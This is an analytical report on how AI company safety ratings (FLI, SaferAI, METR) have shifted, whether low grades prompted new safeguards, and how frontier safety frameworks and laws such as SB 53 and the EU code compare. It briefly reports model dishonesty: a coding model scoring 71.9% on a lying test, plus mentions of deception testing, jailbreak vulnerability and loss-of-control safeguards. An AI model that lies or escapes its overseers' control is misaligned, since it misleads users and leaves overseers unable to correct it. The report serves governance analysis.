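The evidence reviewers see depends partly on which companies cooperate. xAI answered FLI's survey for the December 2025 edition but not for the next one, while Meta did the reverse. The survey affects the grades for information sharing and governance. Judging by the published letter grades, those two domains account for roughly two-thirds of Meta's rise and a similar share of xAI's fall. Some of these changes must reflect what the companies did, but a company that stops replying will look worse even if nothing else changes.

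Finally, each edition covers only the evidence FLI had collected by its cut-off date, and the cut-offs were only months apart (24 June 2025, 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026). The December edition missed Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were all released between the cut-off and publication. FLI grades risk assessment on a company's current flagship model, so a thorough report on one model no longer counts towards the grade once a newer flagship replaces it.

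### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI's ratings go back just as far, but they fall into two sets because it changed its method. In October 2024, Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* reported on the first ratings, which put xAI last. SaferAI used a scale from 0 to 5 at the time and gave Anthropic 2.2, which it soon cut to 1.9.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy caused the cut, though accounts differ about which version did. Anthropic released it on 15 October 2024, and SaferAI graded it about a week later. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the new version "more flexible and nuanced". SaferAI objected that Anthropic had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with vaguer descriptions. The dates rule out the main alternatives. Anthropic's policy changelog dates version 2.2 to May 2025 and version 3.0 to February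 2026, and SaferAI had given up the five-point scale by July 2025.

In that month SaferAI published new ratings, now in percentages, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic's two earlier marks convert to 44% and then 38%. That drop is a real downgrade, because SaferAI applied the same method to a new policy. The 35% isn't comparable with the earlier marks, because by then SaferAI was grading only the text of the framework.

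That change was bound to hurt companies that do more than they promise. Google DeepMind lost second place to OpenAI between the two sets of ratings. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google scored low despite some good safety research because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. The old method would have counted that research in Google's favor, so the drop in rank came mainly from the change in method rather than from Google becoming less careful.

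Stelling and colleagues say that they keep their method fixed so that outsiders can track companies from one version of a framework to the next. Their study is therefore a much better match for the July 2025 ratings:

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

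No company's score rose. The one-point falls at Anthropic and Meta are too small to mean much. xAI's two-point fall may reflect a real change, because the company dropped the capability thresholds in its draft framework between the two assessments.

Unlike these flat scores, FLI's average for the same five companies rose, from 1.76 in July 2025 to 1.87 in December. Both raters could be right, because a company can test more and disclose more without adding firm promises to its framework. So the rise in FLI's grades is not evidence that the frameworks themselves got stronger.

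SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% predates the company's current policy, so listing it with FLI's 2026 grades as a current score would be misleading.

### The same grade for a more dangerous model

All these comparisons are valid only if a C was as hard to earn in 2024 as it is in 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asks its reviewers to use an absolute standard, but it is unclear what that means as models become more capable. In its 2026 report, FLI describes an Anthropic model, Mythos, that found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and could write working attacks for under $50 a run. FLI adds that AI systems now get close to full marks on some of the benchmarks researchers built to measure their most dangerous abilities.

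Suppose a company ran the same set of tests in 2025 and 2026, with the same care. One reviewer might give it the same grade both times, because its practice had not changed. Another might lower the grade, because the tests no longer settle whether the model is dangerous. Both reviewers are applying an absolute standard, but the first is grading the company's effort and the second is grading whether that effort is enough.

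If most reviewers raised their standards over the year that Anthropic stayed at C+, the company could have improved a lot without its grade changing. If most kept the same standards, the unchanged grade is bad news, because the company's safeguards haven't improved while its models have become more dangerous. FLI's published grades don't show which of these happened.

Some of the fall in risk assessment grades reflects a loss of evidence rather than higher expectations. In July 2025 FLI praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on whether a model helps people create biological threats. In December it noted that Anthropic had not run one in its latest round of assessment. By July 2026 no company had run such a trial on the flagship model that FLI examined.

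A rater could measure how far its standards have moved by having reviewers grade some old evidence along with the new. FLI still has its grading sheets from December 2025, when Anthropic got a B for risk assessment. If the current panel graded those sheets again and gave them a C+, Anthropic's latest C+ would reflect stricter marking. If the panel still gave them a B, the latest grade would reflect a decline in Anthropic's risk assessment.

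## Did low scores lead companies to add evaluations or safeguards?

Between July 2025 and June 2026, several AI companies made changes that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for. Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, Meta reported much more testing of its newest model, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta started answering FLI's survey. The survey answers are hard to explain without the ratings, but the other changes each had at least one other plausible cause. There is only weak evidence that a low grade led any company to add a safeguard.

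### Four tests for crediting a rating

A company can make a change after a bad grade for reasons that have nothing to do with the grade. The case for crediting the rating is strongest if a change passes four tests:

- The company made the change after it received the grade.
- The change filled a gap that the rater had named.
- No law or earlier promise already required the change.
- The company or its staff said that the grade mattered.

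Timing is the easiest test to apply, but it can miss a company that improves early because it knows another edition is coming. Companies revise their documents often, so some revision will follow almost any grade, and it matters whether the revision addresses the gaps the rating named. If the law required a change, the company would probably have made it anyway, though the grade may also have had an influence. Statements from companies crediting a grade are the hardest evidence to get, because a company gains little by admitting that a critic changed its mind.

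The kind of change a company makes also matters. If a rater complains that a company says too little about biological weapons, the company could add a paragraph to its framework, run a trial to see how much its model helps novices make them, or block more of the dangerous requests. Only blocking requests makes the model harder to misuse, though the trial might show that the company needs to do so. Raters can see changes in text much more easily than changes in safeguards, so they may miss some of the most useful changes that their ratings prompt.

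The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 report listed steps that each of seven companies could take to raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". A company that cared about its grade should have taken at least some of them.

### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy explains how employees can report misconduct or danger, and how the company will protect them if they do. Employees may be the first to learn that their company has broken its own framework, so FLI wants companies to publish these policies and let outsiders check them for loopholes.

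OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy by July 2025. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) noted that it did so only after press reports about its very restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which stop people from criticising a company. A public copy of the policy has October 2024 in its file name, before FLI released its first Index, so press coverage probably led OpenAI to publish the policy, rather than FLI's ratings.

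The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to match OpenAI. Anthropic soon shared more details of its policy and promised to publish a version of it, which FLI counted as progress in December 2025. The policy was public by the time FLI gathered evidence for its 2026 edition. Anthropic acted after the grade and filled a gap that FLI had named.

The law, rather than low scores, may be part of the explanation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. It also requires companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and to send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to work on its whistleblowing policy that winter, but these provisions don't require it to publish the policy. The European Union's code of practice,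 which Anthropic has signed, comes closer to requiring publication, but it only lists publishing the policy on a company's website as an example of a healthy risk culture.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to flag risks, was also campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Its influence is almost impossible to separate from FLI's, because both groups were asking for the same thing and the initiative supported FLI's research on the quality of these policies.

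FLI had given Google, Meta and xAI the same advice it gave Anthropic. All three faced the same FLI indicator and the same campaign, but a year later none of them had published a full policy. Google had a public code of conduct and gave FLI more details in the survey. Meta said that it shares its policy with the people it covers and that it was writing a new procedure for reporting catastrophic risks. xAI had described some protections to FLI in 2025 but had published no policy.

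Pressure shared by all four companies can't explain why only Anthropic published. Anthropic was probably the most willing of the four. It had publicly given up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024, before FLI had graded any company, and it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. A low mark may have led Anthropic to act sooner, but the less willing companies got the same mark and did not publish.

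The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) scoring may also have given companies too little reason to publish their policies. For one indicator, FLI rated each policy on 29 features, such as whether it covers contractors and whether employees can appeal. Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. Google nearly matched Anthropic without publishing its policy because FLI counted Google's survey answers. A separate indicator rewards publication, but some reviewers may have given it little weight.

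Publishing a policy doesn't show that a company has changed its practices. All nine companies scored zero for monitoring whether whistleblowers suffer retaliation in the year after an investigation and for having outsiders certify that the whistleblowing system works. Meta scored 10 out of 10 for its list of forbidden kinds of retaliation, but it enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, and she faces $50,000 in fines for each breach.

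### Meta's new framework and tests

Meta's case best supports the claim that ratings influence testing. In April 2026 Meta released a new framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and also published a long safety report on a new model, Muse Spark. The table compares FLI's complaints from December 2025 with what Meta had done by June 2026.

| FLI's complaint in December 2025 | Meta's position by June 2026 |
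|---|---|
| The framework covers too few risks | It covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons |
| It is unclear who makes decisions | The Chief AI Officer approves deployment, but the board has no power over it |
| The trigger for safeguards is too high | Meta discloses no test scores that would trigger safeguards for chemical and biological risks |
| Meta gives little detail about its tests | It published methods and results for all three risk areas |
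| Outside evaluation is weak | Eight outside organisations took part |
| Whistleblower protections are not transparent | Meta has not published the policy, but is preparing a new procedure |
| Meta did not answer FLI's survey | It answered |
| Meta has not signed the EU's code of practice | It still declines to sign |

Meta's framework gives a fuller account of threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a model could cause a catastrophe. Meta holds workshops with experts to identify possible catastrophes, works out what events could lead to each one, and designs tests for the steps a model might help with. It considers a scenario only if the outcome is plausible, catastrophic, possible only with general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the list manageable but exclude harm that builds up slowly and that people could still remedy.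 One of FLI's reviewers complained that the framework narrows what counts as a risk.

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark without its usual refusals, and gave some versions software tools for biology. It concluded that without safeguards the model reached Meta's "high" threshold for chemical and biological risk, meaning its release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. It judged that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on that basis. Outsiders can't easily check this judgement, because Meta hasn't said what test scores would count as high.

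Among the outside organisations, Apollo Research looked for deception and loss of control, Irregular tested cyberattack skills, and SecureBio helped with biological risks. Meta told FLI that outside testing finished before the model was widely used inside the company. On this point Meta did better than OpenAI, whose outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after a period of wide internal use.

All of this came after low grades, and much of it filled gaps that FLI had named. But SB 53 already required large developers to publish a framework. The law also requires them to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Meta therefore had to publish much of what FLI had asked for, whatever its grade.

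Meta's outside testing is harder to attribute to legal requirements. SB 53 requires companies to report how much they involved outside evaluators, but a company could truthfully report that it used none. The EU's code asks for outside evaluators, but Meta has refused to sign it. If FLI's criticism changed anything at Meta, the outside testing is the most likely example.

There are at least two other explanations. FLI's reviewers noticed that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a leadership reshuffle, and the new leaders may have wanted more testing anyway. Meta's models had also changed. In December, FLI kept Meta in the Index even though the company had no frontier model. A company that expects to release a stronger model has more dangers to test for and more to lose if it misses one.

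In its list of Meta's progress, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits the company with bug bounties (rewards for people who find flaws) that cover "catastrophic risk factors". But FLI's grading sheets describe a programme that began in 2023, covers only privacy and security flaws, and has not changed since Muse Spark came out. If the grading sheets are right, the programme was neither new nor a safeguard against catastrophe.

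### xAI's response

xAI appears to have responded to its low grade faster than any other company. On 17 July 2025, FLI told xAI to strengthen its draft framework and publish the results of its safety tests in future model cards. xAI published a final framework on 20 August, less than five weeks later. In December, FLI praised xAI for formalising the framework and sharing more about how it assessed risks.

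But xAI had already promised to do both, in the Seoul commitments and in its draft framework. FLI had asked for a framework as strong as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the final version was weaker than xAI's own draft in important ways. xAI removed its commitments to external red-teaming and changed some statements of what the company "would" do to what it "may" do.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked xAI to name the people responsible for managing risks and to explain what would happen when a model crossed a threshold. xAI had not revised its framework by June 2026, and FLI repeated much the same complaints. One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connects them to decisions about releasing a model.

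xAI's tests are harder to judge. FLI's 2026 edition examined Grok 4.1, whose model card includes tests of biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception but none of automated AI research. It doesn't specify any outside testing before release. However, the card dates from November 2025, so these gaps can't show that xAI ignored the advice it received in December.

xAI then stopped answering FLI's survey, which it had done for the earlier editions. SpaceX had bought the company in February 2026, two months before FLI sent out the questions, so the new ownership may explain the silence as well as any resentment of the grades. In either case, a run of low grades had not made xAI more cooperative.

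OpenAI's grade for its framework rose from C to C+ between July and December 2025, although the framework didn't change. FLI wrote in 2026 that five companies, including OpenAI and xAI, had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but its grading sheets date OpenAI's latest version to April 2025, before FLI's July 2025 edition. A company could reasonably conclude from this that it didn't need to revise its framework to get a better grade.

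### The companies that still have no framework

Z.ai has received the most persistent advice. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told it in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 to publish a safety framework. In the July 2025 report, FLI reminded the company, then called Zhipu AI, that it had promised one at the Seoul summit. Z.ai hasn't published a framework, but it isn't simply ignoring raters, since it answers FLI's survey and its chief executive signed the 2025 statement against developing superintelligence.

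Z.ai doesn't seem to have produced a framework in response to criticism, and its testing may have got worse despite praise. In December the Future of Life Institute praised the company for having outsiders assess its models before wide internal use. For the 2026 edition, Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release.

DeepSeek has done even less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) urged it to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. A year later, DeepSeek was still among the worst performers on FLI's safety benchmarks, and FLI found no published tests of its V4 model for dangerous capabilities. Alibaba Cloud has been in the Index only since December 2025. It had no framework then or in June 2026.

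FLI first graded Mistral in July 2026, using evidence from before the company could have seen the result. Mistral's lack of a framework shows that it hadn't kept its Seoul promise, but it is too early to tell whether an FLI grade would make any difference.

In Chatterji and Toffel's study, poorly rated polluters improved most where improvement was inexpensive. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud could also have made inexpensive improvements, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy or answering a questionnaire, but they did neither. One likely reason is that they pay more attention to Chinese regulators than to American raters, and China has no legal framework for protecting AI safety whistleblowers. An American scorecard probably won't influence a company much unless the company's customers, employees or regulators read it.

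### Answering the survey

Five of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) December 2025 Index answered its survey, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose answers FLI counted as progress. In the same report, FLI told Meta to answer the next survey, and Meta answered it.

Meta's decision to answer FLI's questionnaire is the clearest effect of the ratings. Meta answered after it had received a low grade and FLI had specifically asked it to respond, and no law requires companies to complete the questionnaire. It is hard to think of a reason to answer other than to inform or please the graders.

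Participation hasn't grown since then, however. The number of companies that answered stayed at five in 2026, because Meta started answering and xAI stopped. The share fell from 63% to 56%, as FLI had added Mistral to the companies it rates.

The survey may also have led companies to examine their own policies. To answer its questions about whistleblowing, someone at the company has to find out what the policy covers and who handles complaints, and may discover gaps. In the same edition, FLI credited Anthropic both with completing the survey and with promising to publish its whistleblowing policy. This doesn't show that the survey led to the promise, but it could plausibly have started an internal discussion.

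A company can also answer a rater's questions honestly without changing its practices. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. FLI then recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Disclosing the gap was useful to readers, but they would be safer if OpenAI had closed it.

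### What FLI keeps asking for

Three recurring criticisms still applied in June 2026. Companies weren't running human uplift trials on their flagship models, hardly any had independent experts review their safety tests, and their thresholds were mostly in words instead of numbers.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trials of the flagship models it examined in 2026, but found several of slightly older models. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs tried to work out a difficult virology protocol. Panoplia Laboratories had run a randomised laboratory trial comparing novices who used AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet.

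Anthropic's uplift trials were probably not a response to FLI, although the timing suggests one. In December FLI criticised the company for not running one in its latest round of assessment, and Anthropic then ran two for its next major model. But uplift trials were already part of Anthropic's general process for assessing risk, and it had run them before FLI's criticism. It then left them out again for Opus 4.7. That may be a sensible way to save time and money if a new model is only a small step beyond the last one, but we wouldn't expect it from a company trying to satisfy this indicator.

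An independent reviewer checks whether a company's experiments were sound and correctly interpreted, whereas an outside tester runs its own experiments on the model. FLI found no independent review for any of the nine flagship models. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 came close to qualifying, but FLI was examining Opus 4.7 by then.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Raters can reasonably claim some influence, because this followed years of criticism about independence and Illinois won't require annual audits until 2028. But Anthropic's framework already included commitments to outside audits. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman also both pledged access in September 2026, which suggests they were responding to each other or to the same events at least as much as to the July grades.

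The most visible new numerical thresholds came from legislators. Alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which counts more than 50 deaths from a single incident, or $1 billion in damage, as large-scale harm. These figures are almost exactly those in California's law, and Anthropic calls them statutory thresholds. They define how large a harm has to be, but not what test result should make Anthropic strengthen its safeguards, which is what FLI has been asking. Anthropic's thresholds for dangerous capabilities are still mostly qualitative.

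Meta uses some numerical benchmarks for cyberattacks, and xAI has numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. But xAI doesn't say which safeguards it would add if a model exceeded those limits, so it can satisfy a rater who looks for numbers without committing to a specific response.

These three requests are harder to meet than most of FLI's others. Uplift trials are slow, an independent reviewer might embarrass the company, and a numerical threshold could force it to delay a profitable model. Most of the requests that companies did meet were easier. Companies have also abandoned burdensome practices that had earned them praise. In July 2025 FLI commended Anthropic for not training its models on user data. The next month Anthropic changed its policy and began training on user data by default. In December FLI lowered Anthropic's grade for current harms from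 a B- to a C+, citing the change as one reason.

### Who says that the grades mattered?

The most direct claim that ratings influence companies comes from a rater. In July 2026 FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half the companies had taken part, after little or no interest at first, which he said "shows that they care".

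Tegmark may well have heard about such discussions from people at the companies. But he has an obvious interest in believing that the Index works, and he doesn't identify a company, a decision or a safeguard. His remark is evidence that companies pay attention to FLI, which their survey answers already suggest, but not that any of them made a model safer as a result.

Stanford's transparency index has better evidence of influence, because its researchers saw companies disclose new information during the scoring. FLI's lists of progress record what each company did but not why. FLI could add a survey question asking companies what they had changed since the last edition and what prompted each change. Some would flatter the rater or not answer, but an answer that included dates and named the people who made each decision would be much more informative than guessing.

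Companies have little reason to credit a critic, so their silence about the grades is only weak evidence that the grades had no effect. They are more willing to credit themselves, as Anthropic does when it attributes its extra protections against biological weapons to its own policy. Those protections are among the most substantial safeguards any company has described.

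## Have the frameworks converged on a common minimum?

The twelve companies with frameworks mostly cover the same subjects, but their promises differ widely in strength. Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to protecting model weights and names the encryption standards it uses. On security, xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon's security measures 74% and xAI's 0%.

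Convergence could mean that companies' frameworks use the same headings, that they make equally strong commitments under those headings, or that the companies test and release models in the same way. Shared headings are the easiest to achieve and do the least for safety.

### The same headings

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve described deployment safeguards, some form of oversight and a way of updating the document. All except that of Naver, a South Korean internet company, covered the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine said when or how often the company would test its models. Only seven planned to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, without which a dangerous model can look safe.

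The thresholds are also fairly similar. OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Magic all describe a model helping people with little training to make a known biological weapon and a model helping experts to create a new one, though they draw the lines in different places. Microsoft's "high" level covers help for someone with a general science education, whereas G42 is concerned about help for someone with only introductory experience of biology. Google DeepMind refers more loosely to help in "reference scenarios" that leads to severe harm.

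Some of this similarity comes from imitation. GovAI notes that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and most of the twelve were responding to the same list of promises made in Seoul. METR (2025) has since published a template, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, with sample wording and blanks for a company to fill in. But four of the nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index have no framework, so not every company shares even the headings.

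### Different strengths

METR checked whether each element was present, while SaferAI rated how much each company committed to. Comparing the two shows that a shared heading guarantees little about what each company has committed to do.

| Company | METR's elements (out of 9) | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
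| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

Companies with more of the nine elements tend to score higher, but the six that have all nine range from 18% to 34%. The median for all twelve companies is 18%. A framework that combined every company's best provisions would score 51%, which is called the peer ceiling.

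For example, METR found that nine frameworks mention how often to test models, but SaferAI gave seven of the twelve companies 10% or less on this criterion, so at least four of those nine frameworks must contain very little about it. Anthropic got full marks for committing to retest a model after six months of improvements or a fourfold increase in effective computing power.

The differences are largest in risk governance, where the peer ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. The strong provisions are spread across different companies. G42 promises yearly external audits and has a risk committee with named members. OpenAI's board can reverse its executives' decisions, and Naver's board makes the final decision on risk. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Each of these provisions scored 90%, yet nine of the twelve companies got 10% or less for board oversight.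 Setting up a board committee doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so the low median mostly reflects companies' choices.

Risk analysis and evaluation has a published ceiling of only 28%, against a median of 17%, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that strong methods may not exist yet. Judging by SaferAI's own marks, the ceiling is probably closer to 39%, which would double the gap to the median from 11 points to 22. That would still be the lowest of the four ceilings, but companies could improve here too by copying their peers. Copying would help little with measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed, because no company scored above 10% for those.

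### Who has the best provisions?

Stelling and colleagues call Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the "frontier five" because they had the most capable models. Companies outside this group score highest on 24 of the 65 criteria.

One reading is that the leading developers could learn from the others. This is convincing for security, because Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has had to protect customers' data for years. Nvidia runs regular safety drills and Microsoft names senior executives who are responsible for risk, and both look like practices that large companies can transfer from other work.

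Alternatively, ambitious promises may be easy to make for companies that don't expect to build the most dangerous models. G42 can promise strict safeguards for abilities that its models may not have for years. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which makes G42's high marks even weaker evidence of what a leading developer could achieve.

Naver's record gives this second reading some support. Naver scored 90% for aiming to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, reports that Naver replaced that schedule in July 2026 with assessments before and after a product's launch. But Anthropic also dropped its fourfold trigger in February 2026, so companies outside the frontier five aren't the only ones to have abandoned a strict schedule.

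### What almost every framework lacks

The frameworks also have similar gaps. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other four scored 10%. Companies test for the dangers on their lists, mainly weapons, cyberattacks and automated research, but don't commit to searching for new ones. Such a commitment isn't hard to write. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, set up a workstream to find new categories of risk and described its list as "almost certainly not exhaustive", but its current framework has nothing equivalent.

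No company says how much risk it will accept in terms an outsider could check. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or serious injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both fit the text. Without a stated limit, a company can gradually accept more risk without outsiders being able to show it.

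Safeguards against losing control of a model are the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing what its safeguards should establish, such as that a model can't carry out dangerous tasks on its own. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case for safety but didn't say how. The gap is partly scientific, because researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that a very capable model will stay under control. A company could still state in its framework what it would do if no safeguard were ready in time.

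All twelve companies also scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, though no scientific difficulty prevents them from making that promise. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some evaluators the right to publish, subject to redactions, but only under particular agreements.

### What companies actually do

There is much less evidence about practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard external audits. The available evidence doesn't suggest a common standard. Outside testing finished before wide internal use for Meta's Muse Spark and after it for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Z.ai commissioned no outside testing for GLM-5.

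Companies can also interpret similar rules to suit themselves. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes that the Midas Project has tracked. One concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 as its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods.

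Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a material improvement. That same month it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that Google had run additional ones.

xAI had a rule that was easier to check. Its August 2025 framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. The Midas Project is a campaigning group and chose these cases because they looked like failures, so they don't show how often companies break their rules. They do show that a company can share a heading with its rivals, and even have a numerical limit, and still decide for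 itself when the rule applies.

### The legal floor

Legislators have done more than anyone else to set a written minimum. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found four duties in every set of rules it examined: write a safety framework, assess the risks, reduce them, and publish the framework, perhaps with redactions. Most of the rules also require security measures, and the details of all these requirements vary.

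| Rules | What the framework must contain | Start | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including one the model has not reached, with safeguards and security measures | August 2025 | No general audit of the framework |
| California, SB 53 | How the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, assesses and reduces the risk, and secures its models | January 2026 | Optional |
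| New York, RAISE Act | How the developer assesses and reduces severe risks and secures its models | January 2027 | Optional |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as in California and New York | January 2027 | Yearly from 2028 |

The EU's code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta has, must show this another way. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that breach them. The code also covers more than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

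California's law requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Early versions of both laws would have required independent auditors, but legislators removed those provisions. Illinois is the first state to require yearly audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

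The rules differ most importantly in how they treat thresholds. The EU's code requires risk tiers to be "measurable", while California only requires a developer to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds. A developer could therefore comply in California by clearly describing a vague threshold. California's law mostly sets a minimum for which topics a framework covers, but the EU's code goes some way towards setting a minimum for how strong the commitments are.

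SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a power to shut models down, which none of the newer state bills revived. CSIS observes that the strictest proposals failed and that those closer to existing industry practice became law. GovAI describes companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The legal minimum therefore largely reflects what the leading companies had already chosen to write, so it is weak evidence that companies have raised their standards. It could still matter a great deal for a company that has not written a framework.

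### How companies responded

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, becoming the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said this document would serve as its framework under the law. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went further than the law.

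The two documents now cover different risks. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to Anthropic's transparency page, the compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic added risk tiers for manipulation in March 2026, probably because of the EU's code, since American laws don't require them. In February, it had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its voluntary policy, so the law seems to have kept some subjects in Anthropic's published commitments that the company would otherwise have dropped.

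OpenAI also published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver each kept a single document and revised it between February and July. The Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to approaching deadlines in America and Europe, though it thinks the frameworks have "weak teeth".

The timing fits, but companies also had new models to cover that spring. The wording of the revisions is better evidence. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, the longest gap the EU's code allows. In its list of changes, Microsoft said it was adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". The legal minimum seems to have led the company to weaken its earlier commitment.

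xAI moved towards the legal text too. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, it published a lightly revised framework under a new title. In June 2026 it replaced its MASK limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a phrase that closely resembles the language of the EU's code. The code asks for measurable tiers, though, so xAI adopted its vocabulary while dropping a number that anyone could check.

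Other companies did more than reword their frameworks. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, by Zhu's count. Meta's revision added 57, many more than any other in the study, and covered loss of control for the first time. Most of the American bills also cover that risk, so the law may have influenced which risks Meta chose to cover, even though the company hasn't signed the EU's code.

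One provision could strengthen the frameworks without any new law. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost would be similar. GovAI welcomes this as support for a race to the top and wants other companies to copy it. If they did, a better safeguard at one company would put pressure on the others to match it. But the cost condition exempts the safeguards that companies are most reluctant to adopt, and Anthropic would judge whether the evidence was strong enough.

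### Do penalties reward vague promises?

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that skips outside testing for a model breaks its framework if it wrote "we will have outsiders test every model," but not if it wrote "we may." If both wordings satisfy the law, a cautious lawyer will prefer the second. SaferAI's ratings encourage the opposite, because firm promises score higher.

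Anthropic's two documents are the main evidence for this worry. Gallagher argues that the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy was, because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. On this view, Anthropic left the detailed commitments of its voluntary policy out of the document that could be enforced.

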